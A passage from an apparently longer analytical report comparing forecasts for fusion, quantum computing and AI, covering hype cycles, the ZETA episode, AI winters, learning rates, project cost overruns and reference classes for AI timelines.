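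John Mattsson's bet that no quantum computer will break RSA-2048 before 2050 runs much longer. Daniel Bernstein and two other cryptographers, including Daniel Apon, accepted it. Apon asked whether the $2,050 would be adjusted for inflation, since otherwise he expected it to buy very little by the time he retired.

Mattsson argued that quantum computers have no profitable use yet, so investors would soon lose patience. He also distrusted surveys of the people who build them, and compared their optimism with that of fusion researchers. Bernstein replied that popular charts of progress wrongly leave out improvements in error correction and factoring methods. Gidney's result two years later supported Bernstein on that point. Mattsson expected the industry to shrink drastically, but it had not by late 2025, when Bashir cited increased investment as a reason for earlier dates. The bet on a code-breaking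 machine is still undecided, and Mattsson can't win it before 2050.

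## Whether hype cycles shaped the forecasts

John Mattsson expected investors in quantum computing to lose patience. According to a popular theory, investors lose patience with almost every new technology, and the good technologies then recover. If this is right, forecasts made during a boom will tend to give dates that are too early, and forecasts made during a slump will tend to give dates that are too late. Readers could then correct for this by checking whether a forecast was made during a boom or a slump.

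### Gartner's five stages

Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, introduced the theory in 1995 under the name "hype cycle". It takes the form of a curve, with time along the bottom and expectations up the side. Gartner divides the curve into five stages:

- Innovation trigger: a possible breakthrough attracts press coverage, often before anyone has a usable product.
- Peak of inflated expectations: a few successes get publicity, often alongside many failures.
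- Trough of disillusionment: interest fades as trials disappoint, and some suppliers close.
- Slope of enlightenment: companies learn what the technology is good for, and improved versions appear.
- Plateau of productivity: mainstream customers adopt it.

Each year Gartner's analysts place dozens of technologies on the hype cycle curve. Gartner says technologies often take three to five years to move along it, but "some fall off along the way". This exception makes the theory hard to refute, because a technology that never recovers doesn't count against it.

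### How often technologies complete the cycle

In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own technology databases and found that the reports did not consistently fit the model. They suggested studying peaks, disappointments and recoveries without assuming that every technology goes through all three.

In 2016, the investor Michael Mullany reviewed twenty years of Gartner's hype cycle charts. He noted that some technologies on the first chart, including speech recognition, seemed almost ready but took decades longer to mature (the start of his review is reprinted in Machine Learning Times' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles*, 2016). When asked how Gartner's predictions had held up, his firm, Icon Ventures, answered "Not that well". Mullany also concluded that nobody noticed some major technologies even as they became mainstream (listed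 in *Worth Reading*, 2020).

The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (August 2024) extended Mullany's work, estimating that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole sequence of excitement, disappointment and widespread adoption. Of those that fall into the trough, six in ten never recover. Together these figures imply that about half of all breakthrough technologies fall into the trough, since the 20 in 100 that complete the cycle are the 40 per cent that recover. Cloud computing never had a trough, and solar power seems to be spreading without one too.

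A technology in the trough of Gartner's hype cycle has roughly a 40 per cent chance of recovering, although the curve suggests that recovery is nearly certain. This estimate is itself uncertain because it depends on where Gartner's analysts chose to place each technology.

The evidence is better for the first half of the curve. A survey of 405 supply-chain professionals about AI, blockchain and internet-connected devices found inflated expectations followed by deep disappointment (City St George's, 2022). *Modeling Hype* describes a computer simulation in which media attention amplifies expectations until they overshoot. The simulation shows that this process could produce the curve, but not how often it does.

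The hype cycle curve would be hard to use for forecasting even if it were common, because nobody can tell its peak from a point halfway up until expectations have fallen.

### ZETA

One dramatic boom in fusion lasted less than a year. ZETA, a doughnut-shaped machine at Harwell in England, passed a strong electric current through a plasma to squeeze and heat it. On 30 August 1957 its operators detected about a million neutrons per pulse. Fusion would have produced roughly that number at the temperature they had estimated, which was up to five million degrees.

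On 24 January 1958 John Cockcroft, who headed British nuclear research, told 400 reporters that nobody had proved the neutrons came from fusion. According to ITER's *How the "Zeta fiasco" pulled fusion out of secrecy*, the reporters kept pressing until he said he was "90 percent certain". The next morning, one newspaper's headline was "A Sun of our own!" Pease (2008) recalls in *The story of 'Britain's Sputnik'* that most papers expected fusion electricity in 20 years. Four days after the press conference, a member asked in Parliament for a plain explanation of the "successful experiment" (UK Parliament, 1958).

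Lyman Spitzer had already calculated that ZETA could not have heated its plasma so quickly. Basil Rose, a physicist at Harwell, then measured the neutrons directly. In a hot plasma, nuclei collide from every direction, so reversing the current should make no difference to the neutrons. Rose found that the neutrons favoured one direction, and that this direction reversed with the current. Instabilities in the plasma were accelerating some nuclei, and those nuclei produced the neutrons. Cockcroft published a correction in May.

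Forecast dates hardly moved during all this. In 1955, before ZETA existed, Homi Bhabha predicted that controlled fusion was twenty years away, and newspapers gave the same figure in January 1958. In September, four months after the correction, Bhabha and Cockcroft both still estimated roughly two decades. ITER's *The "doughnut method" and the Perhapstron* describes a more cautious magazine article, published a week after the announcement, which warned that control of fusion "might still be a lifetime away".

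The hype damaged fusion's reputation. In the foreword to Hendry and Lawson (1993), *Fusion Research in the UK 1945-1960*, a former director of Britain's fusion laboratory writes that excitement overrode the judgement of the people in charge and left a lasting impression on politicians. British managers cancelled a larger successor to ZETA in 1959 and another machine in 1960. Both decisions had technical reasons. The first design had grown beyond what anyone knew how to build, and the second relied on a simplified theory that ZETA's behaviour had put in doubt.

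Confidence returned after 1968, when Soviet physicists reported far better results from their T-3 tokamak and a British team confirmed them. Laboratories around the world then rushed to build tokamaks, so in this case the enthusiasm followed a technical result.

### Private money for fusion since 2021

The recent boom also began with a technical result. In September 2021 Commonwealth Fusion Systems and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested a large superconducting magnet strong enough for SPARC, and in December the company raised $1.8 billion. According to the Fusion Industry Association, total investment in private fusion companies rose from just under $2 billion in 2021 to nearly $10 billion by mid-2025.

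The companies used their own dates to raise this money, so we can't tell from those dates whether the money changed anyone's expectations. Between December 2024 and June 2025, Metaculus forecasters pushed back their expected date for a 100-megawatt fusion plant by about a year, although investors were still putting money in. In published forecasts, the expected wait for fusion was longest in about 2006, the year seven partners agreed to build ITER. Large commitments of money therefore don't reliably bring forecast dates forward.

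John Holdren, a plasma physicist by training who was President Obama's science adviser, thinks much of the venture capital in fusion is going to schemes with no chance of success. In the Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024), he says he would bet against a successful commercial reactor before 2050. When JET set its record for fusion energy in 2023, he notes, the machine drew about 500 megawatts of electricity, while the fusion power could have generated only about 7. He also notes that NIF, which uses laser fusion, can fire two shots a day at best. A power plant would need about ten a second, over 400,000 times as many.

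The comparison with JET makes newer machines look worse than they are, because JET's copper magnets used much of that electricity and superconducting magnets need far less. Holdren also says he has not followed fusion closely since January 2017, more than four years before the magnet test. But better magnets would not solve the materials problems he describes. Neutrons from the reaction weaken a reactor's structure and make its metals radioactive, so having to replace parts often could make the plant uneconomic.

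### Jensen Huang and the quantum shares

On 7 January 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told analysts that 15 years would probably be an early estimate for very useful quantum computers and 30 years a late one. He thought many people would believe an estimate of 20 years. The next day shares in the quantum companies Rigetti, IonQ and D-Wave fell by between 36 and 45 per cent. Their prices had risen several-fold in the previous two months, helped by Google's announcement of its Willow chip in December.

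Huang had not announced an experiment or a new analysis. His middle figure implied a date of 2045, and the specialists' answers in the Global Risk Institute's 2024 survey had implied nearly 2042 for a code-breaking machine, so anyone who followed the surveys would have learned little from him. The Metaculus date for factoring an RSA number barely changed between December 2024 and July 2025.

Huang soon softened his view. In March he invited quantum executives to an Nvidia event to explain why he had been wrong, and in June he said the technology was reaching an inflection point. Nvidia invested in three quantum companies in September. By October shares in IonQ and Rigetti were well above their level before his remark.

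The Metaculus date fell to 2034 at about the same time, so the forecasters may have been following the investors. But they may just have been slow to account for Craig Gidney's code-breaking design, which needs fewer qubits than earlier ones.

### The AI winters

AI twice lost much of its funding after a period of high hopes. In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to review the field. Scientists wrote to him that human-scale general intelligence was possible in the 1980s. In his 1973 report, Lighthill contrasted such hopes with results that had fallen far short of earlier promises.

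His main technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion". A program that chooses among ten options at each step has 100,000 sequences to search after five steps and 10²⁰ after twenty. A method that solves a toy puzzle can therefore be useless on a real problem. British support for AI shrank to a few universities, and around 1974 the American defence research agency DARPA also cut back its open-ended AI research.

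Many experts were already cautious before the British cuts. The median respondent to Donald Michie's 1972 survey expected a wait of about fifty years. The experts may have noticed the slow progress before their funders did, but without an earlier survey, we can't tell whether they had changed their minds.

AI funding recovered in the early 1980s, partly because Japan's Fifth Generation project alarmed other governments. Companies bought "expert systems", programs that applied rules taken from human specialists, and special computers to run them. In 1984, leading researchers Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky warned that the excitement would end in an "AI winter". The market for the special computers collapsed in 1987, when cheaper machines could run the same software, and DARPA cut its AI funding soon afterwards.

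Published forecasts did not become more pessimistic when funding fell. In 1988, during the funding collapse, Hans Moravec gave his date of 2010, and in AI Impacts' dataset, how far away people predicted AI to be was almost unrelated to when they wrote. This may only mean that the people who still published dates during an AI winter were those who believed in AI.

### The boom after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Bareis (2026), in *Ask Me Anything*, attributes the excitement that followed to prominent Silicon Valley figures and a media frenzy, which reinforced each other. By June 2024, investors had made Nvidia the most valuable company in the world (Haigh 2025, *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*).

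Machine-learning researchers moved their date for high-level machine intelligence 13 years earlier between the surveys of 2022 and 2023. Publicity and technical progress are hard to separate as causes of this shift. ChatGPT ran on a close relative of models that developers could already use, so much of what changed with its release was public attention. GPT-4, released four months later, was a real technical advance. People who followed the research already expected AGI soon before either release. In the summer of 2022, the Metaculus date for the easier of its two AGI milestones was 2028.

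Enthusiasm for generative AI fell in 2024. According to 404 Media, Gartner said in June that the technology had passed the peak of inflated expectations. Goldman (2024), in *Generative AI is getting kicked off its pedestal*, thought the fall would be painful but not a bad thing. According to The Economist, shares in leading Western AI companies had dropped 10 per cent in a month by August, and only 5.1 per cent of American companies used AI to produce goods and services, down from 5.4 per cent earlier that year. It thought "easy come, easy go" was a better guide to AI's future than the hype cycle.

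Anyone who moved their AI forecasts later because of the pessimism of August 2024 moved them in the wrong direction. The time horizons METR measures grew faster in 2024 than before, and faster still in early 2025. The leading AI companies' revenue at the end of 2025 was nearly twice what forecasters had expected.

Daniel Kokotajlo pushed back his forecast date for AGI during 2025, even though investment in AI was booming, because progress had been slower than in his scenario.

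### How hype can bias a date

A boom can shift a field's average forecast without changing anyone's mind. Suppose that 100 researchers expect a milestone in 30 years, and a boom brings in 100 newcomers who joined because they expect it in 10. The average forecast falls to 20 years. If the newcomers leave when the money runs out, the average returns to 30. In surveys that did not follow the same people, both shifts would look like changes of opinion.

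Hagar argues in *Fifty-one Quantum Scientists Just Admitted* that what scientists say in public also depends on who is paying. The article discusses a DARPA-funded paper on scaling up quantum computers, whose lead author used to work at Google. After Google's 2019 demonstration, the industry expected a million qubits by 2030, but actual qubit counts are about a hundred times lower than that forecast implied. The paper's 51 scientists think the goal is several decades further away at the present pace.

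The example is less clear than Hagar makes it sound. The same scientists think a useful machine is possible between 2030 and 2035 if manufacturers adopt the chip industry's methods, and Hagar admits that the paper also serves as a sales pitch for the lead author's new employer. Becker reports a similar gap between venture capitalists, who promise that quantum computing will supercharge AI, and experts, who are unconvinced.

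Journalists can make a cautious field sound more confident than it is. At the ZETA press conference, Cockcroft first gave a careful statement, but reporters kept asking until he gave them a number they could print. When such a claim fails, readers blame the scientists for confidence that came partly from the press.

Disappointment after hype can make forecasts too pessimistic. Lighthill was right that the search methods of his time would not scale, but that was not evidence against methods nobody had yet developed. Researchers later avoided much of the problem by training neural networks to pick out promising options, so programs did not have to search them all.

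### When hype helps a date come true

Hype can also speed up a technology. British investors lost fortunes on railway shares in the nineteenth century, but The Economist points out that the companies used the capital to build the lines. Telecoms firms laid the cables for today's internet during the boom that ended in 2000.

Even a false claim can attract talent. In 1951 Argentina's president, Juan Perón, wrongly announced that his country had achieved controlled fusion. The news led Spitzer to think about how it might really be done, and he went on to found the Princeton programme. According to AIP, around the time of the ZETA publicity the director-general of the physics laboratory CERN supported a proposal to enter fusion research.

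A forecast can therefore be false when someone makes it and become true because people believed it. Suppose a project would take 24 years at its present funding, but its leaders promise to finish in ten. Investors believe them and multiply the budget by 2.4. If all the work speeds up in proportion, the project finishes in ten years. But if half of the 24 years consists of experiments that have to be done one after another, the extra money shortens only the other 12 years, to five, and the project takes 17. It finishes seven years later than promised but seven years earlier than it would have without the promise.

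How far investment speeds up a technology depends on what is holding it back. AI companies could turn investment into computing power within a year or two, and more computing power had reliably improved their models. Fusion companies can buy magnets, but they still have to find out how a plasma behaves in a machine nobody has run. Holdren fears that the rush to commercialise could even delay fusion by locking companies into designs that turn out to be dead ends.

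### What case histories can show about cause

The order of events can rule out some explanations. Lighthill's report came after Michie's survey, so it can't have caused the long timelines in the survey. The ZETA publicity also came after Bhabha's twenty-year forecast, so it can't explain that forecast.

The order of events alone can't show how much hype affected the forecasts. A good result tends to bring attention, money and earlier forecasts at about the same time, and it would do so even if attention had no effect on the forecasts. Investors may also see a result before it is published, so the money seems to come first. And a forecaster may reasonably choose an earlier date during a boom, because more money can speed up the work.

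The choice of cases is another problem. People remember ZETA because Cockcroft had to correct himself, and they remember the AI winters because laboratories lost their funding. Bursts of publicity that turn out to be justified seldom get a name, so the famous episodes make hype look more misleading than a full list of booms would.

A better test would ask the same forecasters for a date just before and just after a burst of publicity that contained no technical news. Huang's remark is the closest case. It cut the value of several companies by more than a third in a day, and the Metaculus date moved by eight months between readings taken seven months apart. But this is a single question, and other news arrived between the readings. It would take perhaps ten or twenty such episodes to tell whether forecasters usually ignore a change of mood or ignored only this one.

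## Studies of many technologies

Three fields are too few to show whether fusion's lateness is unusual. Other researchers have collected forecasts, costs and construction records for dozens of technologies and thousands of projects, and these data give a better idea of what normally happens.

### How often technology forecasts come true

In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 81 forecasts for 2020 from works of the 1990s, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored them from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and each forecast got at least four assessments. A forecast earned full marks if a complete system had passed its tests, was on sale or was in use in any technologically developed country. The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about information, such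 as sensors and communications, averaged 0.87, and those about physical effects, such as weapons, armour and vehicles, averaged 0.65.

These scores barely measure whether forecasters were too cautious. A forecast that something will exist by 2020 gets full credit even if it arrived in 2001, so nearly all the failed forecasts were for technologies that came too late. Kott and Perconti also did not count technologies that arrived without anyone forecasting them. And the scientists gave their verdicts by 2018, two years before the forecasts were due.

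Forecasts score much lower under a stricter rule. Kott and Perconti describe a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, who counted a forecast as right only if the actual wait was within 30 per cent of the predicted one. A forecast made in 2000 for 2020 would have to come true between 2014 and 2026. About 38 per cent of forecasts up to ten years ahead passed, but only 14 per cent of longer ones. It is therefore normal for a long-range forecast to miss, though fusion forecasts have missed by an unusually large margin. Homi Bhabha's 1955 forecast of fusion in twenty years would have passed if fusion had arrived by 1981.

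Older forecasts were also more accurate for information technology than for other fields. In 2002 Albright checked predictions made in 1967 for the year 2000, and judged about 80 per cent of those on computers and communications correct, against less than half in other fields. Albright attributed the difference to forecasters having a trend to follow, since computers were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967. The 2022 tournament fits the same pattern, as forecasters expected too much of hydrogen and carbon capture.

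Famous futurists have done worse than the military writers. On a strict reading, 7 per cent of Ray Kurzweil's predictions were accurate, though his admirers often cite 86 per cent for the same list. Similar readings give 3 per cent for part of a 1997 book by the physicist Michio Kaku and 10 per cent for a 1998 book by the business writer Patrick Dixon. These strict readings are one person's judgements, and they exclude claims that something "may" happen. Most of the errors were too optimistic, often because the futurist had assumed that almost everything would grow exponentially. In 2001 Kurzweil expected unlimited life expectancy by 2011, and in 2016 he expected it by 2029, a slip rate of 1.2.

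Detailed knowledge of an industry seems to help forecasters. The programmer Steve Yegge made nine predictions in 2004, and about half were right on the same strict reading. But he was included in the comparison because his record already looked good, and most of his predictions were for only five to ten years ahead.

### How fast costs fall

Cost records allow a more precise test, because two simple rules describe how the costs of many technologies fall. Under the general form of Moore's law, the cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law, it falls by a constant percentage, called the learning rate, each time the total number of units ever made doubles.

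In 2013 Béla Nagy and colleagues tested these and other rules on 62 technologies. They used the data available up to a past year to forecast later costs, then compared the forecasts with what happened. They concluded that Wright's law did best, "but Moore's law is not far behind" (quoted in *Technological Parasitism*, 2019). The two are hard to tell apart because they give the same curve whenever production grows at a steady rate. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that they usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts, so agreement between them adds little confidence.

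Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used data on 53 technologies to work out how large errors in cost forecasts should be. They treated each year's change in cost as an average rate plus a random shock. If the shocks were independent and about 10 per cent in size, the forecast error would grow with the square root of time, reaching roughly 20 per cent after four years and 40 per cent after sixteen. Real errors grow faster because shocks partly carry over from one year to the next and the average rate is uncertain.

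A successful technology can depart far from its learning curve, as solar panels did. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) gives them a learning rate of 20 per cent, with production doubling about every three years. At that rate, 3.3 doublings in a decade would cut their cost by about 52 per cent, but the paper reports a fall of 90 per cent.

Both rules require a price history. Fusion has none because nobody has sold electricity from it, so forecasters cannot use these studies to predict when it will arrive. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright's original study of aircraft factories concerned better ways of making a fixed design. Fusion and quantum computing engineers are still choosing their designs.

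### Why designs with many interacting parts improve slowly

*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) offers an explanation for differences in learning rates. In its model, an engineer picks one part of a machine at random and tries a new version. The change randomly resets the cost of that part and every part it affects. The engineer keeps the new version only if it lowers the total cost of those parts.

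Suppose every part now costs 0.1, and a new version of any part is equally likely to cost anything from 0 to 1. If d parts change together, their current total cost is 0.1 × d, and the chance that the new set costs less is (0.1 × d)ᵈ / d!, where d! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to d.

- One part: 0.1, or 1 in 10
- Two parts: 0.2² / 2 = 0.02, or 1 in 50
- Three parts: 0.3³ / 6 = 0.0045, or about 1 in 220

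Each success makes the next one less likely. Once the cost of every part has fallen to 0.05, the chance of success is half what it was for a part that changes alone (d = 1) and an eighth of what it was for three parts that change together (d = 3). In the long run, halving the cost takes twice as many total attempts for d = 1 and eight times as many for d = 3. Doubling the number of attempts therefore cuts costs by 50 per cent for d = 1 and by about 20 per cent, a common figure in industry, for d = 3.

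The total number of parts does not affect this long-run rate. A machine with ten thousand parts that engineers can change separately should improve faster than one with a hundred parts that all depend on each other. A single part that is hard to improve can also slow the whole machine's improvement. As the other parts get cheaper, it accounts for most of the machine's cost, which then stays flat for long periods and occasionally drops.

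Fusion reactors have many such connections. Stronger magnets, for example, put more force on the structure and change the space available for cooling and shielding.

The time each attempt takes also matters. Suppose engineers have made ten attempts at a design with d = 3. Halving its cost takes 80 attempts in total, so they need 70 more. That would take 280 years at one machine every four years, but ten weeks at one experiment a day. Real engineers don't choose at random, and several teams can work at once, so 280 years is not a forecast for fusion. Accurate computer models can also replace some attempts, but Livermore's models were wrong about ignition in 2012.

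### How cheap fusion could become

In 2026 Tang et al. estimated a learning rate for fusion from the records of other technologies. They considered three traits that go with slow learning: large units, complex designs and the need to adapt each unit to its customer. Fusion plants are very large and extremely complex, and they need moderate adaptation. This suggests a learning rate of 2 to 8 per cent, whereas earlier projections had assumed 8 to 20 per cent. Lingxi Tang of ETH Zurich told the IET that theirs was the first range based on evidence (*Fusion power may struggle to compete with renewables on cost*).

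Böhnlein, Böse and colleagues (2026), in *Too cheap to meter?*, found even more optimism in 56 earlier works on fusion costs. The average estimate for a magnetic fusion plant was $12,592 per kilowatt of capacity for the first one built and $6,086 for the tenth, in 2018 dollars. The tenth plant comes after 3.3 doublings, so these averages imply a learning rate of about 20 per cent. The authors' simulations of electricity costs imply more than 30 per cent, which they consider rather optimistic. (They cite Tang et al. for a feasible range of 8 to 20 per cent, but this is the range that Tang et al. criticise.)

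The number of fusion plants that must be built before one costs half as much as the first depends heavily on the learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls each time the total number built doubles. At 20 per cent, it takes about nine plants, and at 8 per cent, about 320. At 2 per cent, it would take more than 20 billion, so in practice fusion would never become much cheaper.

Evidence from fission supports the lower range, though not conclusively. Böhnlein and colleagues cite learning rates of 2 to 15 per cent for fission plants, depending on the country and design, as well as cases in which costs rose. But Tang et al. had no fusion plants to measure, and a simpler or smaller reactor might have a higher learning rate than the designs they considered. They encourage researchers to look for such a design. A larger fusion plant, however, can sell a greater share of the energy it produces.

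If the first fusion plants are as expensive as these studies expect, a slow fall in costs would delay profitable plants, perhaps by decades, but not the first fusion power on a grid.

### Which projects run over

Plants also take longer and cost more to build than their builders expect. Flyvbjerg and colleagues compared the actual cost of 11,011 projects with the estimate at the time of the final decision to invest. The table shows six of their 23 project types.

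| Type of project | Average cost overrun | Share more than 50% over budget |
|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 1% | 2% |
| Electricity transmission | 8% | 4% |
| Fossil-fuel power | 18% | 15% |
| Buildings | 58% | 28% |
| IT | 73% | 18% |
| Nuclear power | 120% | 55% |

According to *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* (2024), 61 per cent of solar projects finished on or under budget, compared with 3 per cent of nuclear power plants. A Boston University study also found nuclear plants to be the worst energy projects. The average energy project in that study cost 40 per cent more than expected and finished almost two years late (CleanTechnica, *Investment risk for energy infrastructure construction is highest for nuclear power plants*, 2025).

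Cost overruns are only a rough guide to delays. Nuclear plants take 65 per cent longer than planned, according to a figure from Bent Flyvbjerg's 2023 book quoted in energyskeptic's *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy*. About a fifth of the nuclear projects in *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019) took more than twice as long as planned.

By this standard, some of fusion's delays are ordinary. In 2022 Commonwealth Fusion Systems expected to finish SPARC in three years, so a 65 per cent overrun would move completion to about 2027. ITER's delay is much worse. If the start of research in 2034 is treated as replacing the first plasma planned for 2016, its schedule has grown from ten years to 28, which would put it in the slowest fifth of nuclear projects.

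Fusion's longer history of delay needs another explanation, because a 65 per cent overrun on the twenty years Bhabha forecast in 1955 would have brought fusion in 1988. Fusion scientists in 1955 lacked the working reactor design that nuclear builders start with.

Most IT projects also finish close to budget, but a few far exceed it. The worst overrun in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022) was on a job that was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000. *Why do large projects go over budget?*, from strategy+business, gives an average overrun of 447 per cent for the 18 per cent of IT projects that go more than 50 per cent over. If the average for all IT projects is 73 per cent, the other 82 per cent must have finished slightly under budget on average.

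Flyvbjerg and colleagues think the main difference between good and bad project types is modularity, or how far builders can repeat one standard unit. A solar farm consists of identical panels, while most nuclear plants are one-off designs. The project types they counted as fully modular (solar, wind, transmission and pipelines) had an average overrun of 12 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for everything else. Extreme overruns were also rarer among modular projects. On their fitted curves, about a sixth of the modular projects that cost more than double their budget would cost more than four times their budget, compared with about half of the others.

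The idea is plausible, but their test is weak. They had no measure of modularity, so they ranked the project types by overrun and labelled the best four modular, which makes it unsurprising that these did better. Pipelines also make up 437 of the 612 modular projects, so the comparison is weaker evidence about solar panels than it seems.

### How often progress jumps

None of these averages allow for a sudden breakthrough. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for technologies that leapt far ahead of their trends. The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a record stands at 600 units after rising by 2 a year, and reaches 800 five years later, it has made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

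*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) found that 12 of 38 trends (32 per cent) had at least one clear jump equal to more than a century of progress at the previous rate. Ten events caused these jumps. For example, conventional explosives had become about four times as powerful per kilogram over a thousand years, but the first nuclear weapons were more than 2,000 times as powerful per kilogram as the best conventional explosives.

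The 32 per cent figure is too high for technologies in general, because the researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain a jump. A discussion of *A prior for technological discontinuities* compares it with another list of technologies and gets 42 per cent. But that list also favours promising cases, and some of its categories, such as robotics, cover many technologies that may never have jumped. Many of the trends also span centuries. The average trend had about one large, clear jump per thousand years, so even 32 per cent would give little reason to expect one in a particular decade.

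Some jumps happen when steady progress crosses a threshold. Aeroplanes got faster for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly that far. The first non-stop flight across, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liners. Sales of fusion electricity could jump in a similar way, because they will stay at zero until a plant produces more power than it uses, however steadily the plasma improves.

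A sudden improvement in one component may take decades to matter. In 1987 physicists found a material that conducts electricity without resistance at more than 90 kelvin, 140 years ahead of the trend. Commonwealth Fusion Systems makes its magnets from the same family of materials, but tested its first large one only in 2021.

Neither of the two AI trends in the study, chess ratings and image recognition, had a jump of even ten years. Forecasters can be badly wrong without a jump that large. The Hypermind crowd's 38-point error on the MATH benchmark equaled only about five extra years of progress at the rate it had expected. Changes in the rate of progress may be more relevant to AI than isolated jumps. Grace found sharp changes of rate in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of these at least one change coincided with a jump. She suggests that further fast progress is more likely after a jump,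 but calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

### The three fields compared

Based on these studies, four properties should affect how quickly a field advances. In the table, M marks a measured or recorded fact, and J marks a judgement, such as a designer's or planner's estimate.

| | Fusion | Quantum computing | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per design iteration | More than four years for SPARC (M) | About a year between IBM's large chips of 2021–2023 (M) | Two and a half months between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 (M) |
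| Cost per attempt | €20 billion for ITER on its 2016 estimate, much less for SPARC (J) | Far less than a large fusion machine (J) | From a few dollars for a small test to hundreds of millions for a leading model (J) |
| Smallest useful unit | A plant with about 50 megawatts of net electricity (J) | For code-breaking, perhaps 100,000 to a million physical qubits (J) | One model on one computer (M) |
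| Is partial progress useful? | Hardly, without electricity to sell (J) | A little, mostly for research (J) | Yes: three companies had annualised revenue of $30.4 billion at the end of 2025 (M) |

The 50-megawatt figure is the minimum that the National Academies' *Bringing Fusion to the U.S. Grid* (2021) gives for an American pilot plant. Commercial plants would probably be larger. Commonwealth Fusion Systems plans 400 megawatts for ARC, the power plant that would follow SPARC, according to Slashdot's *Commonwealth Fusion Makes the Physics Case For Its 400 MW Reactor*.

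The iteration times exaggerate the contrast somewhat. AI companies and chip makers work on several versions at once, so the gap between two releases is shorter than the time it took to develop either. Fusion researchers can also experiment without building a new machine. At NIF, they nearly tripled the energy gain with the same laser, although they can't turn that laser into a power plant by changing the target.

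AI's greatest advantage may be that partial progress is useful, because companies can spend the revenue from an imperfect model on the next one. A fusion company has to persuade investors to fund every attempt until a reactor works. Quantum companies are closer to fusion companies in this respect, even though they can build new chips much faster than fusion companies can build reactors.

AI also needs physical infrastructure, which may progress more like construction projects than like software. Flyvbjerg and colleagues have no category for data centres. The closest may be buildings, which have an average overrun of 58 per cent, but a data centre should be more predictable because it holds thousands of identical computers. Its power supply could matter more. A forecast that assumes new nuclear plants will power the computers should allow for much more delay than one that assumes solar farms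 or gas turbines.

Factories can make robots in large numbers, which favours rapid learning. But robots have to be tested in real time with physical objects, and faster computers don't speed up those tests. Slow progress in robotics could therefore delay high-level machine intelligence even if AI had already automated most office jobs. Automated AI research depends much less on robots, although it still needs data centres and electricity.

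## Reference classes tested on AI progress

People who compare AI with other technologies usually pick a set of past cases that seems similar and infer a date from it. They seldom start from properties such as short design cycles and early revenue, which suggest that AI should advance faster than fusion. Six of these reference classes have had serious supporters, and we can test them against events up to December 2026. We assess four outcomes separately because a class can predict one well and another badly.

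- **Capability.** AI won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 and proved the Riemann hypothesis in 2026, but no system can do everything people do.
- **Automation of AI research.** METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly thanks to AI. Its staff also found that none of the tests AI models designed were useful.
- **Physical tasks.** Robots fold laundry slowly, and driverless cars serve some cities but can't yet handle every road.
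- **Economic effect.** Three leading companies' annualised revenue at the end of 2025 was nearly twice what forecasters had expected, but only about 0.1 per cent of American output.

### Technologies that stay decades away

The oldest reference class contains technologies that experts repeatedly said were close, including AI itself. Open Philanthropy (2016) quotes Katja Grace's summary of a common complaint that AI researchers "have always been very optimistic and continually proven wrong". Grace did not find this complaint compelling. People who did rarely gave a date of their own, so anyone testing their view has to infer the date it implied.

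In the 2016 survey, machine-learning researchers gave high-level machine intelligence even odds of arriving by 2061, which was 45 years away. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave an earlier date, 2047. If AI had behaved like fusion in the joke, the date would still have been 45 years away, in 2068. A sceptic who corrected the 2016 forecast for the two decades of optimism that AI Impacts suspected among experts would have moved it to about 2081. The milestone has not arrived, so the sceptic may still turn out to be right. For competition mathematics, however, the 2016 forecast was about 26 years too late, and adding years to it would have made it worse.

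AI also has fewer failed predictions on record than its reputation suggests. Muehlhauser (2016) checked the original sources and found that the worst exaggeration lasted from 1956 to about 1973. Some predictions from those years did fail. In 1957 Herbert Simon expected a computer to be world chess champion within ten years, and it took forty. In 1962 I. J. Good guessed that machines would take over the hardest scientific problems in 1978, and by 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994. That is a slip of 16 years in 8, or a slip rate of 2.

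Other famous examples are doubtful. In 1970 Life magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the same article got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him Ronald. After 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, and the boom of the 1980s was mainly about expert systems. Most of the failed predictions therefore came from one generation of researchers, and they don't show that every later generation made the same mistake.

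The reference class predicts AI progress best on physical tasks. Muehlhauser notes that Simon qualified his much-quoted remark that machines would be capable of "any work". Simon expected people to keep their greatest advantage in rough manual work, controlling some kinds of machinery, and face-to-face service jobs. Robots have indeed been slow to take over such work, and self-driving cars arrived later than their developers promised.

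### Ambitious research goals

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to turn a reference class into a probability. He imagined someone who had gone into isolation in 1956 and learned each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that nobody had yet built AGI. He defined AGI as programs that do virtually any mental task as well as a human and no more expensively. Davidson asked what probability this person should give to AGI being built by the end of 2036.

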